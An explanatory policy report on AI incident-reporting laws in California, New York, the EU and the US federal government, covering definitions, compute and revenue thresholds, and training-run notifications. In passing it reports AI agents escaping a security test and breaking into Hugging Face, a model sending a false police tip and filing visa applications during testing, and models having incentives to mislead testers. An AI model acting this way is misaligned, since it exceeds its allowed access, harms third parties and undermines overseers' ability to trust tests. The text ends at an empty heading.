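# Incident Reporting Requirements for AI Developers: Thresholds, Incentives and Limits

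## What AI reporting requirements are and what they are for

An AI reporting requirement is a legal duty for the developer of an AI model to give a public authority certain information, most often about something that has gone wrong. A developer that reports on time may continue to train the model, sell it and use it internally, unless another law prevents it. The requirement gives officials information they may need, but what they can do with it depends on their other powers.

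Recent AI reporting laws target frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. California and New York identify them by the amount of computation used in training and, for some duties, by revenue. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also includes a reporting duty.

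In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) escaped from a security test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of this and similar incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

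Developers may have to send three kinds of report. An incident report describes an event in which a model or agent did something it should not have done. A training-run notification tells the authority that a developer is training, or plans to train, a model above a set size, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A periodic risk summary is due on a fixed schedule. Under the RAISE Act, for example, large frontier developers must send New York summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, and the state's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An authority that receives only incident reports learns about a model after it has misbehaved. A training-run notification comes earlier but can include little about the model's behaviour, because the model is unfinished. The quarterly summary describes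 risk, but the company that runs the model writes it.

### Hazards, near misses and harm events

A loose carpet on a staircase is a hazard because it could injure someone, even if it hasn't yet. If someone trips on it but catches the banister, that is a near miss, and if they fall and break a wrist, that is a harm event.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) base their account of reporting on the distinctions between hazards, near misses and harm events. They use "incident" only for near misses and harm events, and call a hazard an issue or a flaw. For an AI agent, a hazard might be a test environment with an unguarded route to the internet. It would be a near miss if the agent found the route and an engineer cut it off before it caused harm, and a harm event if the agent got through and damaged somebody's files.

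Near misses are worth collecting because they carry much the same information about a hazard as accidents do, and there are far more of them. When someone trips on a loose stair carpet, whether they catch the banister is mostly luck, and the carpet is equally loose either way. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from health care of up to 300 near misses for every harm event. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but if it is similar, a law that requires reports only of harm will miss nearly all of the evidence.

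Governments define AI incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already happened, while California's also covers some deception by a model that raises the risk of catastrophe. In voluntary guidance from October 2026, summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US federal agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. This definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company, so an agent that escapes its test environment without doing damage counts as a near miss in Wei and Heim's terms but as an incident in the federal ones. Comparing incident counts from two systems therefore requires checking which definition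 each uses.

### Learning and accountability

Governments collect incident reports to help the industry learn from failures, so that other companies do not repeat them, or to hold a firm responsible for harm it has done. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries and found that few achieve both aims.

Learning and accountability require nearly opposite reporting systems. A government that wants to learn needs many candid reports, including reports of near misses that outsiders would never have noticed. It gets them by promising not to punish, by hiding the reporter's identity, and sometimes by sending the reports to a body with no power to fine anyone. American aviation staff, for example, can report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. For accountability, reports must be compulsory, since a firm at fault won't volunteer them. They must also name the firm, because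 investigators can't easily follow up an anonymous report, and they should go to a regulator with the power to inspect and penalise.

When one reporting system is used both to learn from incidents and to hold firms accountable, the threat of punishment discourages candour. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a frank account of what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it is very useful to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, but just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms which fear litigation sometimes keep fewer records in the first place, so information may be lost before anyone writes a report. They advise that a government with both goals may need two separate systems.

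This finding describes a tendency seen in case studies and the safety literature, and Wei and Heim accept that one system could in theory serve both purposes. The usual compromise is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a party from some penalties if it reports promptly and truthfully. GovAI recommends that governments pilot one. India's guidelines for a national AI incident database go further and would let parties report without threat of penalty.

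The EU and New York have chosen the accountability design, in which reports are compulsory and backed by fines. But GovAI criticizes existing regimes largely because the industry does not learn enough from them. These laws were not mainly designed to produce that learning, and requiring reports of near misses under a system of fines may not fix the problem.

### The reporting chain

Even when the law is clear and the developer means to obey it, a reporting requirement works only if six steps succeed. Someone at the company must detect the event, classify it as reportable and report it. The authority must then receive the report in a form it can use, investigate, and make sure the developer corrects the fault. If any step fails, the whole process fails. For example, nobody can classify an event that nobody noticed, and even an excellent investigation achieves nothing if the fault remains uncorrected.

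Detection deserves more attention than it gets, because a reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not start until the developer detects the incident. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic, another frontier developer, was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. As Hoefer recounts, Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October, so such a deadline would have started about two months after the incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. Automated monitoring helps but misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

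The Hugging Face breach also shows that the duty to report an incident depends on how it is classified. California officials said that the breach fell below the state's mandatory threshold, but OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the EU Act but that future incidents may not be.

An authority can easily collect and file reports, but a weakness common to several companies' models will show up only if someone reads their reports side by side. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no instrument, in the EU or anywhere else it examined, that creates a body to do this. Each duty requires one actor to report on what lies within its own control.

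The last two links are also weak. According to GovAI, the EU regime does not require an independent outside investigation of an incident or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Wei and Heim add that researchers have yet to agree on methods for investigating AI incidents.

The public can still learn about an incident when the reporting chain breaks. The breach involving OpenAI's agents became public although California's law did not require a report, and limited, voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons from it. But without a working chain, disclosure is not guaranteed, and the public learns only what a developer, a victim or an outside researcher chooses to share.

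### The main regimes in December 2026

American states have moved faster than Congress. California's law is in force, although officials are still working out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), discusses the choices the state faces. New York has opened a registration portal ahead of its law's January start, and the state can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, which has similar requirements and adds independent audits, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

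The federal position is less clear. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website during testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that disclosing and remedying such incidents was a national security obligation for all AI companies, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays reporting by Axios, notes that the statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. This leaves it unclear what law a company would break by not reporting an incident.

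By late November, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would make incident reporting mandatory, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the field. In September, AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Its commitments, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* listed them in December, cover internal controls, in-house teams, outside auditors and an independent oversight committee, but not incident reports.

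| Regime | Status, December 2026 | The duty in one line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Sidhu and colleagues; The Paypers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases | National Law Review |
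| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk to the European AI Office "without undue delay" | Schwab and colleagues |
| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | In force as of July 2025; later changes unconfirmed | Report illegal content to the government and give users a channel for reporting problems | Wei and Heim |
| US federal government | No statute; White House demand of October 2026 | Disclose incidents and remedy harm, with no stated penalty | Aydogan; Tam |

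Unlike the other requirements, China's is triggered by unlawful content, so it might not cover an agent that broke into another company's servers without producing such content.

### How rare the duty is elsewhere

Outside these regimes, few working reporting duties exist. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU. They read laws, bills, official guidance and national strategies up to 30 July 2026, and recorded an absence where a completed search found nothing. Of their 105 records on serious incident reporting, 78 are absences. Ten of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, and France and Germany have only the duties in EU law.

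The count of the other 27 records overstates how much reporting is required, because it includes provisions that only recommend reporting and some that promise reporting systems that do not yet exist. Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty works only if it has an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution on the use of generative AI in the courts.

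Many of the duties also do not apply to AI developers. South Korea has binding obligations for companies that build large models, but its only reporting provision is in voluntary guidance for financial firms. India's provisions apply to public authorities, online intermediaries and others, but not to the companies that train the models. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no provider in their sample with a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents.

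That study is a working paper and open to corrections, but a separate assessment reached a similar conclusion. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to the end of August to rate the readiness of 24 countries, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Australia may be next to adopt reporting requirements. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would pass laws requiring frontier AI companies to report incidents rapidly, with a new regulator and significant penalties. The same day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft legislation, thresholds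 for which companies would be covered, or start date.

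## Which developers must report: compute and revenue thresholds

Australia's government will have to decide which companies its law covers when it drafts it. California, New York and the European Union have already chosen a scope threshold, the test that decides which developers or models a duty covers. All three use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations in the two states and a tenth of that, 10^25, in the EU. California and New York also reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

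### Why the laws count operations

A law would ideally cover models according to how dangerous they are, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Training compute can be estimated earlier, because a developer has to reserve chips before a large training run starts and so already knows roughly how many operations it will use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the AI Act but do not bind developers, give another reason for using compute: it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

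The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. It is still useful because developers have made most of their progress by training with more resources. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, concluded that the most advanced models at any time are generally those trained with the most computation.

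For an ordinary ("dense") language model, the estimate takes one line:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four happen when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters.

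A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only about a third of California's, so a developer that sold the model in both places would have to report incidents to the EU but not to California. Austria's regulator RTR puts a real model of similar size, Meta's Llama 3 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. A model with 400 billion parameters would reach California's threshold at about 42 trillion training tokens.

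A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's examples assume that an H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves 50% of it. At that rate, 20,000 chips would train the 400-billion-parameter model in about six weeks. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can check the company's figure the same way.

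### What goes into the total

The formula can greatly overstate the training compute of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The Commission offers 6ND only for some dense models. For other models, a developer multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, counting only the parameters each token uses if the model is a mixture of experts. If a model has one trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold. Putting all one trillion parameters into the formula would give 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold.

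For its compute threshold, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and other material modifications. New York uses the same wording.

The EU guidelines are more detailed. As a general rule, a developer counts all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If it uses a model to generate private training data, it must count the compute used to generate all of that data, including what it discards. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The guidelines do not mention the compute used to generate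 the answers being scored, but it should presumably count under the general rule.

The Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The California and New York statutes don't specify an estimation method or a margin of error.

### The tests in the three laws

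Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be general, meaning that it is trained on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A model that can only design proteins would fall outside the law, however much compute its training used.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents that involve its frontier models. Most of the law's other duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so a smaller one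 that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under SB 53.

The revenue threshold leaves an odd gap. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations before it sells anything. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework and would face no civil penalty for failing to report them.

The gap was smaller in an earlier draft, which set the revenue threshold at $100 million and let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the Assembly committee, legislators raised the threshold and removed that power, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns.

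New York's tests are now nearly the same as California's. Its RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An amendment replaced much of the text with California's, and the governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the amended version of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue face civil penalties for failing to report. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Companies that host other developers'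 models, or build products on them, are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

The EU has no revenue test. Its guidelines treat it as a sign that a model is general-purpose if the model was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". Only providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents.

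A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than expected from its training compute, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission will not accept the provider's own safeguards as such a reason. The provider must comply while the Commission decides. Releasing the model under an open licence does not exempt the provider from the systemic-risk duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

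A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original training compute and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

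Providers of models put on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this grace period to a model's whole lifecycle, which generally includes the developer's later work on the model, so an updated version of an older model may also be covered.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25, or designation by the Commission |
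| Who must report incidents | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | Every provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Who faces penalties for not reporting | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Every provider with the duty |
| Who can change the threshold | The Legislature | The Legislature | The Commission |
| Source | California Legislature | New York Legislature | European Commission |

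### How many developers the tests catch

None of the three governments appears to have published a count of the developers it covers. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The number has probably grown since. The Assembly committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would take about 100 times as much compute to train as models in 2023. Neither state's statute explicitly requires developers to disclose training compute, so outsiders can only estimate it.

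New York's first official count of large frontier developers should come from its register. These developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The office that administers the Act must publish a list of those that have filed. The list will omit frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, although they must also report incidents.

The EU evidence does not show how many developers are above the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 operations in the following months, but one developer may own several of them. The Commission has also questioned companies about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي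 الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It has not named these companies, and some may have no model above the threshold.

### The dispute over compute

The dispute over compute thresholds took shape in 2024. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work well. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute only as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They favored using other evidence to decide what safeguards those models need.

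In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety protocols, outside audits and large penalties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold but mainly requires reports and published plans, so covering a harmless model by mistake does much less damage than it would have under SB 1047. Missing a dangerous model is still harmful, because the state may never learn what it did.

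Algorithmic progress is probably the best-known objection to a fixed compute threshold, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the compute needed for some capability fell by a hypothetical two-thirds every year, one that first required 10^26 operations would require about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A developer could then build it without having to report incidents to California.

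The effect of better algorithms on a compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. They do little harm if the aim is to find the companies at the frontier, since those companies use them too and still train with the most compute. But if the aim is to find every model that could cause a certain kind of damage, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Legislators should then set it from current estimates of efficiency, not those of 2023, when President Biden's executive order used 10^26 operations. The EU has the first aim, since its AI Act covers models that match the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that standard to change. SB 53 mixes the two aims, because it covers only frontier models but defines a catastrophe by a fixed amount of harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

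As companies spend more on training, a fixed compute threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. They had a commercial interest in the change, but experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold.

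Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large "parent" model, is a harder problem for compute thresholds. The small model acquires much of the parent's ability, but the EU guidelines let the developer leave out the compute that trained the parent. For example, a developer might train a 20-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, after privately generating one trillion of them with the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Training takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Generating the data takes about 8 × 10^23, at two operations per parameter for each token, since the parent is not being trained. The total is 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU threshold, and it excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the parent.

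The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act also covered distilled models with capabilities similar to the parent model's if their compute cost more than $5 million, a figure from Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendment dropped this provision. In California, even a frontier developer need not report an incident with a small distilled model, because the duty covers only its frontier models. The law only encourages it to report incidents with its other models.

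Developers can also get better results after training by letting a model work longer on each problem or by running many copies of it together. None of the three thresholds counts the operations used this way. The laws do count the reinforcement learning that a model usually needs before extra working time helps much. But a training threshold treats two companies running the same model alike, even if one uses far more compute to run it, and raising or lowering the threshold would not change that.

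A company might also try to stay below the thresholds by dividing itself or its training. Splitting into subsidiaries would not get it under $500 million, because both states add up the revenue of affiliates. Dividing the training might work better. Suppose one company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the initial run, and an unrelated company uses the same amount for reinforcement learning. The finished model's total compute is over 10^26 operations. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute the person has used or intends to use, and neither company has used that much. A court might read the definition more broadly. The second company would become a provider under the EU's one-third rule.

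Developers could also understate their compute. An EU provider is expected to document the assumptions behind its estimate, and if it fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. California requires no similar filing, so its officials would have to rely on outside estimates or on an employee who used the law's whistleblower protections.

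### Smaller models, open models and agents

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left out smaller, specialised models, which he warned might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. He also warned that a law about only the largest models could give the public false reassurance. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not solve that problem, because it keeps the 10^26 threshold and defines foundation models in a way that excludes specialised ones. The Legislature stated in the law that smaller companies' models, and models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that it might then need to legislate again.

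Matias and Zhang argue that the risk from such models is already urgent. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. Matias and Zhang conclude that compute thresholds cannot account for agents, and that better criteria would include an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. They describe the RAISE Act's test as based partly on training cost, which is true of the 2025 text but not the amended one, though their criticism applies equally to both.

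The worm demonstration shows that some models anyone can download have a dangerous capability, and many of their developers probably fall below California's threshold. It does not measure how often small models cause harm in practice.

There is a good case for giving incident reporting a lower threshold than other duties. Maintaining a safety framework is a yearly expense, whereas a developer files incident reports only when something goes wrong, though it must still watch for incidents and know which ones count. California has partly adopted this approach by applying its incident duty without a revenue test, and the EU's incident duty applies at a tenth of California's compute threshold.

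A lower threshold would help much less with open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run it on their own machines, and the developer usually cannot see what happens there. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend to the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. This could cover hosts and the firms that build agents, which New York's definition leaves out. But many more companies would have to report, some of them tiny, and officials would have much more to read. California has a less burdensome but weaker arrangement, in which members of the public may report incidents but the state need not review the reports.

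### Alternatives to a fixed number

A regulator could add models by name. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and an expert panel can alert the Commission to candidates. The Commission can consider the number of parameters, the size of the training data, test results and reach, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. This lets the EU cover models that need less compute because of distillation or efficient training. Neither state law expressly gives an official the same power. But the Commission must first notice the model, and the provider's duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision, so designation is likely to miss the first incident with an unfamiliar model.

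Legislators could instead set the threshold by capability, for instance by covering any model that can break into a well-defended network. This would track the danger more directly, but a developer could not be sure whether a model met the threshold until it had trained the model, and someone would have to choose the tests and keep them current. Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers, and that researchers lack reliable methods to prevent this. For now, capability tests look more useful for covering models that fall below a compute threshold than as the only criterion.

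Another option is to regulate the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) because they think much of the risk comes from how a company works rather than from the properties of any single model. They suggested choosing which companies to cover by criteria such as spending on AI research and development. Such a law could require a covered company to report incidents involving any of its models, including small distilled ones. A spending test would also cover well-funded laboratories with no products to sell, which California's revenue test misses.

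California's expert working group, which Newsom convened after the veto, was wary of thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, because they might overlook important companies. It considered training compute perhaps the most attractive option, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). A compute test misses a rich company's small, efficient model, while a spending test misses a small company's cheap but capable one. A law could cover developers that meet either test, but most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that exceed both its compute and revenue thresholds.

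Any test a government picks will need revision, and the working group advised legislators to provide a way to replace the measure as well as update the number. The EU has the quickest procedure on paper. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, whenever necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). But progress has been slow. The Commission was due to brief member states on its plans in September 2025. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi.

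California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations, and the Legislature has to act on them. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and more are due every year after that. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Companies can predict fairly well whether a compute threshold will cover them, but outsiders are less able to verify it. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can make rules to implement it, but the 10^26 and $500 million figures are in the statute, so changing them would almost certainly require a vote of the legislature. The office can recommend updates in its annual report, the first of which is due in 2028.

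## Reports on training runs and internal use

Besides requiring incident reports, governments have tried to learn about models before anything goes wrong, while developers are planning them, training them or using them only internally.

Early notice of a training run would help officials know which companies to question. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let regulators demand a company's code, data and model weights. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that regulators would already have to know which companies to investigate, and that outsiders see no sign of a model that never leaves the company. A training-run notification would give officials the company's name and the date it expects to finish training. If officials know that a company will finish a large model in August,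 they can book testers to examine it before release. If they expect it to be good at hacking, they can warn hospitals and power companies to fix their systems first.

Officials can't learn how a model will behave from a notification that it is being trained. They need test results or reports on how the company uses the model. AI companies often keep a "helpful-only" version of a model for internal research, which complies with any request, while customers get a version trained to refuse harmful ones. Both come from the same underlying model, so their training compute may be almost identical. Likewise, notice that OpenAI was training a model would not have revealed that its agents would later break into Hugging Face.

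### The American experiment of 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. These companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who owned and held the model weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

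The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its dangers, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control. Because nobody can test for these dangers before training, the order also set provisional compute thresholds. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. This lower threshold could have covered the specialised biology models that California's SB 53 leaves out.

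Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second.

The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The Act lets the president require reports from companies, including for studies of what industry can produce. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department argued that defence suppliers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know who was making them, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. The department added that the government needed to prepare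 for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

Companies did file reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it wrote that it had collected the information, and it referred to companies that had completed the survey. The proposed rule did not give their names, number or answers, so readers cannot judge from it what the government learned. BIS estimated only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a wide range for an agency that had just surveyed the industry, though confidentiality may explain it. It also wrote that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the compute threshold.

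BIS then proposed a rule to make reporting regular, announced in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions on the topics in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After one notification, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. BIS estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each company if there were 15.

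The proposal also raised the cluster test's network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. The second change could have extended the test to a company that trained a model across several linked buildings.

BIS had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump rescinded the order behind the rule on 20 January 2025. The survey responses are therefore the only reports the experiment is known to have produced.

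### Whether a quarterly report arrives in time

A company can finish a large training run in less than a quarter. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is close to that of an H100. Together they have a theoretical maximum of 10^5 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations a second, which meets the cluster test in the order. If they achieve 40% of their peak speed, they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, and the time needed to reach 10^26 is:

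10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

If companies had to report only past activity, a company that began a run on 1 May and finished it around 30 May would report it to BIS on 15 July, more than six weeks later.

BIS avoided most of this problem by asking companies to report their plans. A notification due on 15 April would have to cover everything planned until 15 October, including a run due to start in May. But a company that decided on 16 April to start a run on 20 April would not have to report it until July. Companies would also have 30 days to answer questions, so one could finish a 29-day run before telling the government how it was protecting the weights.

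These gaps matter less for longer runs. Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The longest interval between BIS's quarterly dates was 92 days, so a 92-day run would always be under way on at least one of them. On the example cluster, such a run would perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations. With a million of the same chips, however, a company could perform 10^26 operations in three days. A deadline tied to the run, such as 30 days before it starts, would work better than a fixed calendar date.

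Cluster reports should give a longer warning, because building a data centre takes much longer than 29 days. They show who could train a large model, but an owner may instead rent its chips to someone else or use them to serve customers. The 2023 order partly addressed renting by directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their chips to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking.

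### Notices now in law

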